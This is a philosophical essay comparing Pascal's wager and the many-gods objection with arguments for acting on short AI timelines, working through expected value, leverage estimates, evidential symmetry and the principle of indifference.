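# Evidential asymmetry between a wager and its counter-wager: Pascal's rival gods and AI timelines

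## Wagers, counter-wagers and the case for betting on short AI timelines

A wager argument is an argument for acting on a hypothesis because of what is at stake if it is true, even if another hypothesis is more probable. The best-known example is from the *Pensées*, where Blaise Pascal argued that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that people should wager that God does because they stand to gain everything and lose very little. Some researchers now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence. Nobody knows when AI will transform the world, but these researchers urge people to act as if it will happen within a few years, because people's work would matter more in that case.

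The standard objection is a counter-wager, a wager of the same form that recommends the opposite act. Against Pascal's wager, a different god might exist and damn those who believe in Pascal's. Against the bet on short timelines, AI might come late, and the people who hurried will have used their effort badly. The hypothesis behind a counter-wager is called a mirror hypothesis because it reverses which act has the better outcome. A wager and an equally strong counter-wager cancel, so anyone who wants to act on one of them needs a reason to prefer it. Four ideas from probability and decision theory help describe what such a reason would be.

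### Credence, expected value, odds and the Bayes factor

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain and should have a credence of 0.2 in no rain, because credences in possibilities that exclude one another and cover every case must sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences to betting. A person with a credence of 0.8 in rain can pay $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Someone with credences of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 and $30 for $100 tickets on each, collect on exactly one, and lose $5 whatever happened. So someone who raises their credence in early AI must lower their credence in late AI.

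An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence in the state of the world that produces it. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = $4.50 and declining it has an expected value of zero, so standard decision theory recommends the bet. (Philosophers usually speak of expected utility, which measures outcomes by how much the person values them instead of by money.) If the bet pays out only when a die lands on six, the expected value is still positive, at about 83 cents, although the bettor will lose five times out of six. A bet can therefore be worth taking even when it will probably lose, and every wager argument relies on this.

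The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, or of some particular rival. A racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. Evidence multiplies the odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the hypothesis than under its rival.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the rule with mortality figures. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year, so the odds that a randomly chosen one died were roughly 1 to 114. People aged at least 75 made up about 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived, so learning that the person was in that age group gives a Bayes factor of about 10. The new odds are about 1 to 11, a probability of 8%. Fairly strong evidence can therefore leave a hypothesis improbable if it was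 improbable enough to begin with. A fact that both hypotheses predict equally well has a Bayes factor of exactly 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it is.

### Pascal's wager as a decision table

Alan Hájek's *Pascal's Wager*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates several arguments in Pascal's notes. The first compares only the outcomes. Whoever wagers for God gains everything if God exists and loses nothing if not, so probabilities hardly seem to matter. Pascal then imagines an opponent who objects that the stake may be too high, since a religious life requires worldly sacrifices. In reply, Pascal supposes that the chances are even and points out that an eternity of happiness is a far bigger prize than a gambler would need at those chances. The third argument, the one usually called "Pascal's wager", drops the assumption of even chances.

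| | God exists (credence *p*) | God does not exist (credence 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The three *f*s stand for finite values, such as the pleasures a believer gives up or an unbeliever enjoys. Wagering for God has an expected utility of (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁), which is infinite for any positive *p*, even one in a billion. Wagering against God has an expected utility of (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃), which is finite. Only a credence of exactly zero avoids this result, and Pascal's defenders think it dogmatic to be certain that God does not exist.

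The wager does not need an infinite prize. Hájek and Jackson observe that its audience is finite, so someone in it has the lowest positive credence in God, and a finite prize large enough to move that person will move everyone else too. If the lowest credence is one in a million and a religious life reduces happiness by one unit, a prize of a million units is enough to offset the expected loss.

Whether the prize is infinite or just very large matters once a wager has a rival. On the ordinary arithmetic of infinity, a 0.1 chance of an infinite reward has the same expected utility as a 0.9 chance of one. So does tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God. Hájek and Jackson think it clear that a person should prefer the 0.9 chance, but the plain expected-utility rule gives no reason to. Two gods who each offer infinite bliss therefore have the same expected utility, however strongly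 the evidence favors one of them. With equal finite prizes, nine times the credence means nine times the expected value. Anyone who wants evidence to decide between a wager and its counter-wager must keep the stakes finite or add a rule for breaking infinite ties.

### The leverage argument

An AI timeline is a hypothesis, or a probability distribution, about when AI will reach a stated level. Some forecasters predict when AI research and development will be fully automated. Others predict when transformative AI will arrive. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, loosely defines this as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals were at odds with human interests.

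The leverage argument is the argument that people should act as if timelines are short because their work would matter more in that case. Leverage means how much good an action does if a given hypothesis is true. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), separate it from the probability of each timeline, and the two multiply:

value of aiming at a timeline = credence in that timeline × leverage if it is true

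Suppose someone gives short timelines a credence of 0.2 and long ones 0.8, and could do five units of good if timelines are short but only one if they are long. Aiming at short timelines has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and aiming at long ones has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so aiming at short timelines is better in expectation even though they are less likely.

Two premises usually support the claim that people have more leverage when time is short. The first is that short-timeline worlds are more neglected. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, governments, funders and new researchers will have had little time to start working on AI risk, so each person already working on it will contribute a larger share of the total effort. The second is that these worlds are more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. Taylor and MacAskill expect progress through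 the critical period to be faster if it starts sooner, which would give institutions less warning and make it harder for developers to use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. If the risk of an AI takeover were only 2% in a slower-moving world, nobody could lower it by more than two percentage points.

The distribution of risk across timelines can also favour betting on short ones. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, notes that a person who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall may expect most of the remaining risk to lie in unusually fast scenarios. Someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophe should then concentrate on those scenarios, even if they expect slower progress. All of this depends on how large the differences in leverage are, which Forethought and others dispute.

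In a post for Multiplier, Trevor Levin puts rough numbers on the argument. Levin starts from the dates when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects, rather than the date when AI reaches some level. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had endorsed a rough distribution of those decisions over four periods. Levin multiplies each period's share by an estimate of leverage and rescales the results to sum to 100%.

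| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Weighting gives the largest share to the period that had the smallest, which can reverse a practical choice. Levin considers a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027 and makes a person 40% more effective in each later year up to 2036. On the unweighted shares, the student misses about 15 points' worth of decisions and gains 40% of the next 45 points, or 18, so the degree is worth taking. On the weighted shares, the student misses 44 points and gains about 17, so it is not. This result depends on the multipliers, which Levin took from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. Levin warns that they may be totally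 wrong.

Even at face value, the multipliers are small compared with anything in Pascal's table. The multiplier for the earliest period is nine times the one for the latest. Someone who came to believe that decisions after 2036 mattered more than nine times as much in total as those before 2029 would have to switch to betting on long timelines. So, unlike the original wager, the leverage argument can be outweighed by ordinary evidence.

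Some recent calls to prepare for very short timelines hardly need the leverage argument, because they treat short timelines as the likelier ones. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how far AI had automated research at the AI company Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, took the report as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, put the median at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, and urged people outside the technical field to choose work that produces results within six to twelve months. It is less clear whether Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, can do without the leverage argument, since he gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less than a 50% chance. Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than that, and also plans with no fallback if 2027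 passes without the crucial events.

### Two kinds of mirror hypothesis

A counter-wager needs a hypothesis under which the recommended act is the wrong choice. Such a hypothesis assumes either a different state of the world or a different effect of the act.

| What the mirror hypothesis reverses | Pascal's wager | The wager on short timelines |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | A different god exists and damns Pascal's believers | Transformative AI arrives late |
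| The effect of the act | Pascal's God exists but punishes people who believe for the sake of a reward | AI arrives soon, but the work makes the outcome worse |

The familiar objection to Pascal's wager is that a rival god might exist, and the nearest counterpart for AI timelines is the possibility that AI arrives late. Ord lists kinds of work that are valuable mainly if there is time, such as founding a research field, building a movement or completing a PhD. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people joined over the following 17 years. Someone who skips projects like this because they expect AI soon gives up that growth if AI comes late. The case for betting on late AI is a full counter-wager, since it too rests on how much good the work would do if its hypothesis is true.

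A counter-wager that reverses the effect assumes the same state of the world as the original wager but claims that the action has the opposite effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the wager, William James thought that God might not give the infinite reward to people who seek belief for Pascal's mercenary reasons. A slightly stronger version of this objection has God punish them. The debate over pausing AI development contains a similar reversal. Supporters of a pause expect it to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) replies that a pause would probably end the investment boom behind AI progress, that restarting would be difficult, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential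 risk.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects both factors in that calculation. Grace thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, and considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little. Neither writer offers measurements. Grace presents these views as quickly written impressions, and wolajacy's case depends on a guess about how investors would behave. Even a perfect forecast of when AI will arrive would not resolve their disagreement, which is about what a pause would do.

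Both reversals can apply to the same act. American export controls on advanced chips were meant to hold back Chinese AI, and they may succeed if transformative AI arrives soon. Ord's essay for Forethought suggests that if it arrives in 2035, the controls may have backfired by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. For an act like this, evidence about timing bears on whether the act helps or harms, as well as how much.

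### Short and long timelines as parts of one distribution

Late AI is not an exact analogue of the rival god, because most forecasters spread their credence over many years rather than believing in a short or long timeline as a person believes in one god and not another. Ord's March 2026 distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a prominent advocate of short timelines, had a distribution that implied a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The forecasts that followed METR's report are shorter, but "short" and "long" still refer to parts of a single distribution, and the year that divides them is chosen for convenience.

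Evidence can support both short and long AI timelines. Fast recent progress is a reason to expect transformative AI early, and possible bottlenecks in computing power or investment are reasons to allow that it may come late. A philosopher who invents a god solely to reverse Pascal's payoffs has no comparable reason to believe in it. The payoffs on the two sides of the AI case are also not equal and opposite. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an impact and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving first. On those estimates, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, whereas a believer who picks the wrong god may lose everything.

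So late AI is not a mirror image of early AI in the strict sense of having the same probability and reversed stakes, but the two can still balance. If early AI is half as likely and work aimed at it would do twice as much good, the expected values are equal and don't favor either. Invented gods balance because nothing tells them apart, while timelines would balance because the reasons on each side happen to offset one another. In either case, what evidence would break the tie?

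## Pascal's rival gods and the attempts to choose between them

Philosophers have argued about how to choose between Pascal's God and a rival since the eighteenth century, when Denis Diderot dismissed the wager, remarking that an imam could reason just as well the same way. His point became known as the many-gods objection. Defenders of the wager have since proposed several kinds of evidence that might favour one god over another, and critics have attacked each kind.

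### From Diderot's imam to a god who rewards sceptics

Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, puts Diderot's remark into a decision table. One possible god saves only Christians, another saves only Muslims, and each lets everyone else cease to exist at death. If salvation is infinitely good and both gods have a positive probability, Christian belief and Muslim belief both have infinite expected utility. Non-theism (atheism or agnosticism) has only finite expected utility because neither god saves non-theists. So Diderot's remark blocks Pascal's argument for Christianity in particular, but either belief still has higher expected utility than non-theism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Jeff Jordan accepts the "ecumenical" conclusion that people should choose some theistic religion and hope it is the right one.

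An atheist could reply by adding a god who saves everybody. Non-theism would then also have infinite expected utility, but non-theists would be saved only if that god existed, while Christians would be saved if either that god or the Christian-favouring one existed. To offset this advantage, the atheist needs a god who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. Duncan reports that Jordan traces this god to the Victorian writer Leslie Stephen in 1898. In the previous century, David Hume had similarly suggested that a god offended by human folly would have mercy only on philosophical sceptics.

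| | Christian-favouring god | Muslim-favouring god | Sceptic-favouring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose non-theism | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

All three choices now have infinite expected utility. This requires only that the atheist have a credence above zero in the sceptic-favouring god, not believe in it, which would be a form of theism. Many philosophers reserve a credence of zero for contradictions. According to what Duncan calls the ambitious many-gods objection, any non-zero probability of a sceptic-favouring god defeats the wager.

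Some rival hypotheses involve no god. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers discuss one they call Atheism+, taken from Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, in which undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* adds an atheistic Buddhism in which people reach nirvana by clearing their minds, which thinking about God hinders. Either possibility undermines the ecumenical reply, since theists of every kind would miss the reward.

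### Why the odds still matter when the prize is infinite

Duncan thinks the ambitious objection fails, and uses two lotteries to explain why. In each, someone draws a marble from an urn of 999,999 black marbles and one white one. A SAFE BET ticket pays a million dollars if the marble is black, and a LONG SHOT ticket pays the same if it is white. SAFE BET is clearly the better ticket, and it is still better if the prize rises to a trillion units of happiness. Duncan thinks it must also be better when the prize is infinite, even though both tickets then have the same expected utility, as Hájek and Jackson's 0.1 and 0.9 chances did.

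Other defenders of the wager make the same point. Askell, in *Common objections to Pascal's wager*, illustrates it with a choice between two doors to heaven. Jackson, in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, adds that if such options were equal in value, a one-dollar bribe would make it rational to take the option with the worse chance.

A theory that explains why SAFE BET is better should also make the relative probabilities of the gods matter. Duncan considers two such theories. The first, from George Schlesinger and Jordan, adds a rule to decision theory that when several options have infinite expected utility, one should choose the option most likely to deliver the infinite reward. The second, which Duncan prefers, replaces infinity with a finite number, H, large enough to make worldly gains and losses insignificant. SAFE BET is then worth 0.999999 × H and LONG SHOT 0.000001 × H, so SAFE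 BET is worth almost a million times as much.

If heaven's value H is finite and God's probability is as low as 1/H, the expected value of salvation is only one unit, and worldly pleasures could outweigh it. Duncan answers by choosing a larger H. Alan Hájek has objected that a perfect god would not offer a salvation that could have been better, and that rival sects could start a bidding war over whose heaven was worth more. Duncan replies that H only represents the idea that salvation is incomparably better than anything in this life, and is not a measure of heaven. He therefore gives every god in the table the same H, which rules out a bidding war by assumption and makes the choice between the gods depend on their probabilities.

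Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, recommends a finite prize for a different reason. Standard decision theory requires people to prefer a higher chance of the better prize and to be indifferent between gambles with equal expected utility. Nobody can do both when the prize is infinite. Jordan accepts that a finite wager will persuade fewer people, because someone whose credence in God is low enough can reasonably turn it down.

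### How small a gap can decide

With finite numbers, Duncan can work out when Christian belief beats non-theism. Let *c* be a person's credence in the Christian-favouring god and *s* their credence in the sceptic-favouring god. Christian belief earns H in the first case and non-theism earns H in the second. Everything else that can happen to either person is an ordinary finite gain or loss. If *a* and *b* are the totals of those finite outcomes, each weighted by its probability, then:

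expected utility of Christian belief = *c* × H + *a*

expected utility of non-theism = *s* × H + *b*

Belief is better when *c* × H + *a* is greater than *s* × H + *b*. Collecting the H terms on one side gives (*c* − *s*) × H > *b* − *a*. The difference *b* − *a* is the expected worldly cost of being a believer. Calling it *f* and dividing by H gives Duncan's result:

Christian belief is better if and only if *c* − *s* > *f*/H

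The Muslim-favouring god does not affect the left-hand side because neither the Christian nor the non-theist earns H if that god exists. A comparison with Islam works the same way, but there the Muslim-favouring god would matter.

Suppose a religious life means giving up 1,000 units of happiness (*f*) and H is a thousand trillion units. Belief is then better if *c* exceeds *s* by more than one in a trillion. Since H can be as large as anyone likes, *f*/H is practically zero, and belief is better whenever *c* is greater than *s*. Duncan's example uses credences of 0.00002 and 0.00001. Both gods are extremely improbable, but with these values of H and *f* the believer would give up 1,000 units for an expected gain of ten billion.

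So the ambitious objection fails. It can justify non-theism only if the sceptic-favouring god is practically as probable as the Christian-favouring one, not merely possible. But the wager depends on *c* being greater than *s*, even if only by a tiny amount. If *s* were greater by the same amount, everyone should avoid belief.

### Scripture, morality and a gap of 0.001%

Duncan still thinks the wager fails, because nobody can tell which of the two credences should be higher. The New Testament is evidence for the Christian-favouring god, while no scripture supports a god who saves sceptics. Duncan rates the New Testament as extremely weak evidence at best. The Gospels contradict one another in places, their writers were not eyewitnesses and worked decades after the events, and other religions have their own scriptures and miracle reports. But given the inequality, even extremely weak evidence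 would be enough for the wager to succeed, so Duncan needs something to offset it.

Many theologians hold that God is morally perfect, and Duncan argues that a morally perfect god would not refuse to save people because of an innocent belief. The philosopher Philip Quinn had defended a god who does refuse, on the ground that nobody deserves an infinite reward and so nobody is wronged by not receiving one. Duncan replies with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. None of the children had earned any candy, but the teacher has still treated that child badly. The argument counts against any god who saves only one group. Duncan thinks it lowers the probabilities *c* and *s* to a small fraction of 1% at most, but not to zero, since Quinn's position is not wholly unreasonable and the argument could be mistaken.

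Duncan then argues that the sceptic-favouring god is slightly less immoral than one who saves only Christians. Pascal's wager is for people who lack sufficient evidence that God exists, so sceptics are following the evidence and wagerers are going beyond it. Duncan thinks a perfect god would not provide too little evidence for Christianity and then save only Christians. He also thinks a perfect god would not provide too little evidence of its own existence and then save only those who respected the lack of it, but this seems less preposterous. The sceptic-favouring god therefore has a small advantage to weigh against scripture.

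Duncan doubts that anyone who has weighed scripture against morality can confidently judge one god even 0.001% more likely than the other. Duncan therefore concludes that the wager is indeterminate, and calls this the modest many-gods objection.

The tiny numbers matter less here than Duncan suggests. It is easy to see that someone with two tickets in a million-ticket lottery is twice as likely to win as someone with one, even though their chances differ by only 0.0001 percentage points. Similarly, credences of 0.002% and 0.001% differ by only 0.001 percentage points, but one is twice the other. If two gods started out equally probable, evidence with a Bayes factor of 2 would be enough to separate them that far. It is harder to compare historical testimony with moral plausibility, because they are different kinds of reason and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. This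 would be just as hard if the two credences were near 30%.

Duncan also needs more than a rough tie. Someone who thinks scripture very slightly outweighs the moral argument should wager, because H turns any difference in probability into an enormous expected gain. The modest objection works only for people who decline to rank the two gods at all. Defenders of the wager think the gods can be ranked and have offered several ways to do it.

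### Tradition

Jordan proposes excluding invented religions before the comparison starts. He thinks a person can give zero credence to a "cooked-up" theology that has nothing in its favor except logical possibility, just as a person can be certain of having had parents although it is logically possible to have had none. In the version that Pasternack examines in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2012), Jordan treats religions without a living tradition as "maximally implausible", because generations of believers and critics have tested the traditional religions and nobody has tested the invented ones.

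Pasternack objects that clever people in the past did not know what people know now. Thomas Aquinas may have been as able a thinker as Isaac Newton, but he argued for a first mover without knowing the law of inertia, which undermines a step in that argument. People also believed for centuries that demons spread disease. The age of a belief is therefore a poor guide to its truth, and Pasternack thinks it is far too weak a reason to ignore every newer hypothesis. A belief's age might still be some evidence for it, though, and on Duncan's inequality a slight advantage would be enough.

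In *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (2001), Saka criticises Jordan's restriction on epistemological and anthropological grounds. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saka asks what could justify leaving out an option that everyone admits is possible when the stakes are so high. The question is particularly awkward for wagerers because they tell atheists not to round a small credence in God down to zero, yet they round down their own credence in a god who favours sceptics.

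Jordan also filters hypotheses by whether they are "live" for a person, meaning that the person could accept them without revising a large part of what they already believe. Most people could become theists more easily than they could become Druids. This may well be a reason to choose one religion over another, since a drastic change of belief is burdensome, but it does not make the religion any more likely to be true. An imam has different live hypotheses from a French Catholic, so the filter does not answer Diderot's objection.

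Some defenders accept this dependence on the audience and claim only that the wager worked for Pascal's contemporaries, who supposedly had to choose between Catholicism and agnosticism. Saka answers that the French had learned about Islam from the Crusades and about Protestantism from several wars of religion.

The philosopher Franklin thinks that people choosing a religion should consider only realistic possibilities, as safety engineers at nuclear power plants do, and ignore gods with strange motives. The comparison works only if people know which gods are realistic. Engineers can dismiss a type of failure because they understand the machinery or have records of how often it breaks down, but someone choosing between gods has no such understanding or records.

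Pasternack prefers to exclude hypotheses that do not fit in a decision table. An action needs a stable payoff in each column, so the table cannot include a trickster such as the Norse god Loki, who might reward one worshipper and reject another on a whim. Atheists can accept this rule because it does not depend on any religious view. But a god who reliably saves sceptics and annihilates believers has a stable policy, so this rule does not exclude the most troublesome rival.

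### Simplicity and the methods of science

William Lycan and Schlesinger compare choosing among the many gods to a familiar problem in science. Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of measurements, just as infinitely many curves pass through the same points on a graph. Scientists still choose between theories by looking for further evidence, and when several fit it equally well, they usually prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger think wagerers can use the same methods to choose a god. For example, a single perfect being might seem simpler than a god with a special rule about sceptics.

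Armour-Garb (1999) argues in *Betting on God* that this strategy fails, but defends the wager and thinks there is another way around the many-gods objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Armour-Garb with those who say the wager at least supports theism in general, which brings back the problem of the sceptic-favouring god.

Schlesinger also appeals to the Principle of Sufficient Reason, which holds that everything has an explanation. Saka objects that people who accept a version strong enough to lead to God are probably theists already and do not need a wager, while people who reject it will not agree that it makes theism more probable than atheistic Buddhism. Saka thinks the appeals to simplicity and testimony face similar problems.

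A preference for simple hypotheses can help to rule out a god who cares about the colour of people's slippers, but even if a perfect being is the simplest god, it does not follow that a perfect being would save believers. Duncan starts from the same idea of a perfect god and concludes that such a god is slightly more likely to favour honest sceptics.

### Testimony and relative probability

Askell weighs the evidence for and against the sceptic-favouring god. The evidence for this god is that God has apparently stayed hidden and has made humans capable of basing their beliefs on evidence. The evidence against is that God has also made humans capable of calculating expected utility, and that there is a great deal of historical testimony about gods who reward belief. Askell suspects that the evidence against is stronger. She also doubts that belief and disbelief could have exactly the same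 chance of leading to heaven, and asks what evidence could support such a symmetry.

Duncan considers much of the same evidence as Askell, who treats the testimony as probably decisive. Duncan treats it as nearly worthless and thinks the moral argument may cancel it. Askell, replying in a blog post with a limit of 100 words, does not explain how to weigh the two sides. Duncan has a whole chapter, but leaves a full assessment of the New Testament to others.

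Jackson and Rogers show how someone who has already settled on credences can rank gods. They assume that nobody can experience infinite happiness in a single moment, so heaven is infinitely good only because it lasts for ever. They multiply each worldview's yearly pleasure or pain by the person's credence in it, add up the results over longer and longer periods, and find the ratio the totals approach. Their example uses a fictional man called Peter and invented numbers, with each worldview offering its own followers 10 units of happiness a year.

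| Worldview | Peter's credence | Duration of reward and punishment | Yearly pain for other people | Relative value of choosing it in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 0.50 | 100 years | 10 | 2 |
| Universalism (everyone is saved) | 0.20 | infinite | 0 | 2 |
| Platonism | 0.10 | 10,000 years | 10 | 2 |
| Buddhism | 0.10 | 100 trillion years | 10 | 2 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | infinite | 10 | 4 |
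| Hinduism | 0.03 | infinite | 10 | 4 |
| Islam | 0.03 | infinite | 20 | 5 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | infinite | 20 | 3 |

Atheism is the best choice after a century, but the worldviews with infinite afterlives eventually overtake it, and Peter should choose Islam. He finds Islam no more probable than Mormonism or Hinduism, but it ranks higher because its hell is twice as painful. The three would tie if their punishments were equal. Jackson and Rogers accept that someone with a high enough credence in Atheism+ should remain an atheist, but they expect most people to find some religion with an infinite afterlife more probable. Their method gives Peter a definite answer but takes his credences as given.

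In the later chapter, Jackson argues that this makes the evidence for a religion easier to use. Christianity, even if improbable, only has to be more probable than any other religion that offers infinite goods. Jackson would not be surprised if many Western atheists already thought it was. But as Diderot's remark suggests, atheists raised in Cairo might well think the same of Islam.

Jackson also claims that atheism is irrational if it is more likely that at least one traditional religion is true than that atheists go to heaven and theists go to hell (Atheism+). This condition is too weak if each religion saves only its own followers. Suppose that ten religions have a probability of 1% each and Atheism+ has a probability of 2%. The religions are jointly five times as probable as Atheism+, but a person who follows one of them has a 1% chance of salvation, while an atheist has a 2% chance.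 The argument requires that a single religion, or a group of religions whose gods would accept the same believer, be more probable than Atheism+.

In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy explains Paul Bartha's proposal for using the payoffs to constrain the probabilities of rival gods. Bartha scores salvation as 1 and every other outcome as 0. He requires people's credences to be stable under a rule that raises the credence of a god when wagering on that god has an above-average expected score. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a jealous god, who saves only those who wager on it, and a very nice god, who saves everyone. Wagering on the jealous god brings salvation whichever god exists, so it scores 1, but wagering on the nice god brings salvation only if the nice god exists, so its expected score is 0.5. Repeatedly applying the rule raises the jealous god's credence from 1/2 to 2/3, then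 to 6/7, and on towards 1.

With two jealous gods, the same rule increases whatever lead one of them had at the start. A credence of 0.51 becomes 0.52, then 0.54, and continues towards 1, while a credence that starts at 0.49 falls towards 0. The rule does not supply the original lead. Oppy also doubts that a belief's usefulness can ever adequately justify giving it a higher credence.

### Are the rival gods really without evidence?

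Some pairs of rival gods are perfectly symmetric. Pasternack gives the example of an invented god who demands that people wear purple slippers indoors, and nobody has more reason to believe in this god than in one who forbids them. Duncan makes a similar point about morally imperfect gods. A flawed god might well save only Christians or only sceptics, so the moral argument does not count against either possibility. The New Testament does not describe a flawed god, so scripture does not help to choose between them. Askell asks what could support a perfect symmetry, and in cases like these the complete lack of evidence is an answer. It is also why many people would apply the principle of indifference and give the two gods equal credence.

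The historical religions are different, because people have real arguments for and against them. Jackson notes that Pascal argued for Christianity from fulfilled prophecies before he presented the wager. Michael Rota, a more recent defender of the wager, uses arguments about the fine-tuning of the universe and the resurrection to claim that Christianity is at least 50% likely to be true. Duncan puts the probability of the exclusive forms of Christianity far below 1%, though he allows that other forms may be more probable. The two figures therefore cover different sets of doctrines, but much of the gap arises because the two philosophers judge the same texts and arguments differently.

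Duncan thinks the wager also limits how much this evidence can help. A god who saves only Christians is much easier to defend if that god has given everyone sufficient evidence for Christianity, but Pascal's wager is for people who lack such evidence, since those who had it would hardly need to wager. Jackson can answer that the evidence might be too weak to justify belief but still strong enough to make one religion more probable than its rivals. That is possible, but the evidence would have to be good enough to rank the gods, and people since Diderot have disagreed about whether it is. None of them has been able to check a prediction about the afterlife, so there is no track record to show whose judgement of the evidence is better.

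## Evidential symmetry: no reason either way versus conflicting reasons

Nobody has any reason to think a god who demands purple slippers is more likely than one who forbids them, so the two clearly deserve equal probabilities. Someone who compares a Christian god with one who saves sceptics has plenty of reasons, but they conflict and nobody can weigh them against each other, so it is less clear that these gods are equally likely. This matters for wagers because new evidence can break a tie between equal probabilities far more easily than it can settle a conflict of this kind.

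### The principle of indifference and a shelf of books

Two propositions are evidentially symmetric for a person who has no more reason to believe either one than the other. Under the principle of indifference, evidentially symmetric propositions get equal credence. If exactly one of *n* symmetric propositions is true, each gets a credence of 1/*n*. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of a person who knows only that someone is about to flip a coin, and not whether the coin is fair. A credence of 1/2 in heads seems right, and any other number seems arbitrary.

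Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf where every cover has a single colour. The book is either red or not red, and there is no evidence about which, so the principle seems to require a credence of 1/2 in red. But the book is also either red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour, which gives red a credence of 1/5. A way of dividing up the possibilities is called a partition, and philosophers call this conflict the problem of multiple partitions. The problem would disappear if one partition were the natural one, but Greaves points out that nothing settles whether turquoise is a separate colour from blue and green.

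Continuous quantities are harder still, because several partitions may look equally natural. Suppose a factory makes square plates with sides of up to two feet. Indifference about length gives a credence of 1/2 that the next plate has sides shorter than one foot. Those same plates have areas below one square foot, and the maximum area is four square feet, so indifference about area gives a credence of 1/4.

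The same difficulty arises for AI timelines, where ignorance alone does not supply a neutral starting point. Suppose someone knows only that transformative AI will arrive in between one and a hundred years. If they spread their credence evenly over the years, they give the first ten years about 9%. If they treat a wait of one to ten years as just as likely as a wait of ten to a hundred, they give the same period 50%.

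Roger White thinks the fault may lie in judging symmetry too freely, rather than in the principle of indifference, which many philosophers have concluded is false. Suppose, in the bookshelf example, that a person has no more reason to believe that the book is red than that it is not red, or vice versa, and that the same holds for red and blue. If symmetry carries over from one pair to the next, they have no more reason to believe "not red" than "blue". But they must have more reason to believe "not red", since blue is only one of several colours that a book that is not red could be. This contradiction does not involve credences, so the principle of indifference cannot have caused it, and at least one of the judgements of symmetry was mistaken.

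*Indifference to anti-Humean chances* distinguishes two versions of the principle. According to the stronger version, all the possibilities a person recognises are symmetric whenever there is no evidence about them. The weaker version, which White and John Maynard Keynes defended, requires equal credences only if the possibilities really are symmetric, and does not assume that a lack of evidence makes them so.

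On the weaker version, an atheist who wants to balance one god with another has to show that they match. A god who demands slippers and a god who prohibits them roughly match, because swapping the demand and the prohibition turns one into the other. But a god who demands purple slippers does not match the whole group of gods who demand slippers of some other colour, even though there is no evidence for any of them.

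### Do the unforeseen effects of an act cancel out?

The principle of indifference is also central to a dispute about ordinary good deeds. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people are ignorant of nearly all the consequences of their actions, and that consequentialism, which judges acts by their consequences, therefore cannot guide them. *Clues for consequentialists* replies that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, and that people have good reason to follow them. Greaves instead examines how the unknown consequences enter the calculation.

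Greaves gives the example of a person who helps an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, and they then delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a consequence of the help. G. E. Moore suggested that the effects of an act fade with time, and J. J. C. Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on the act probably grows with each generation.

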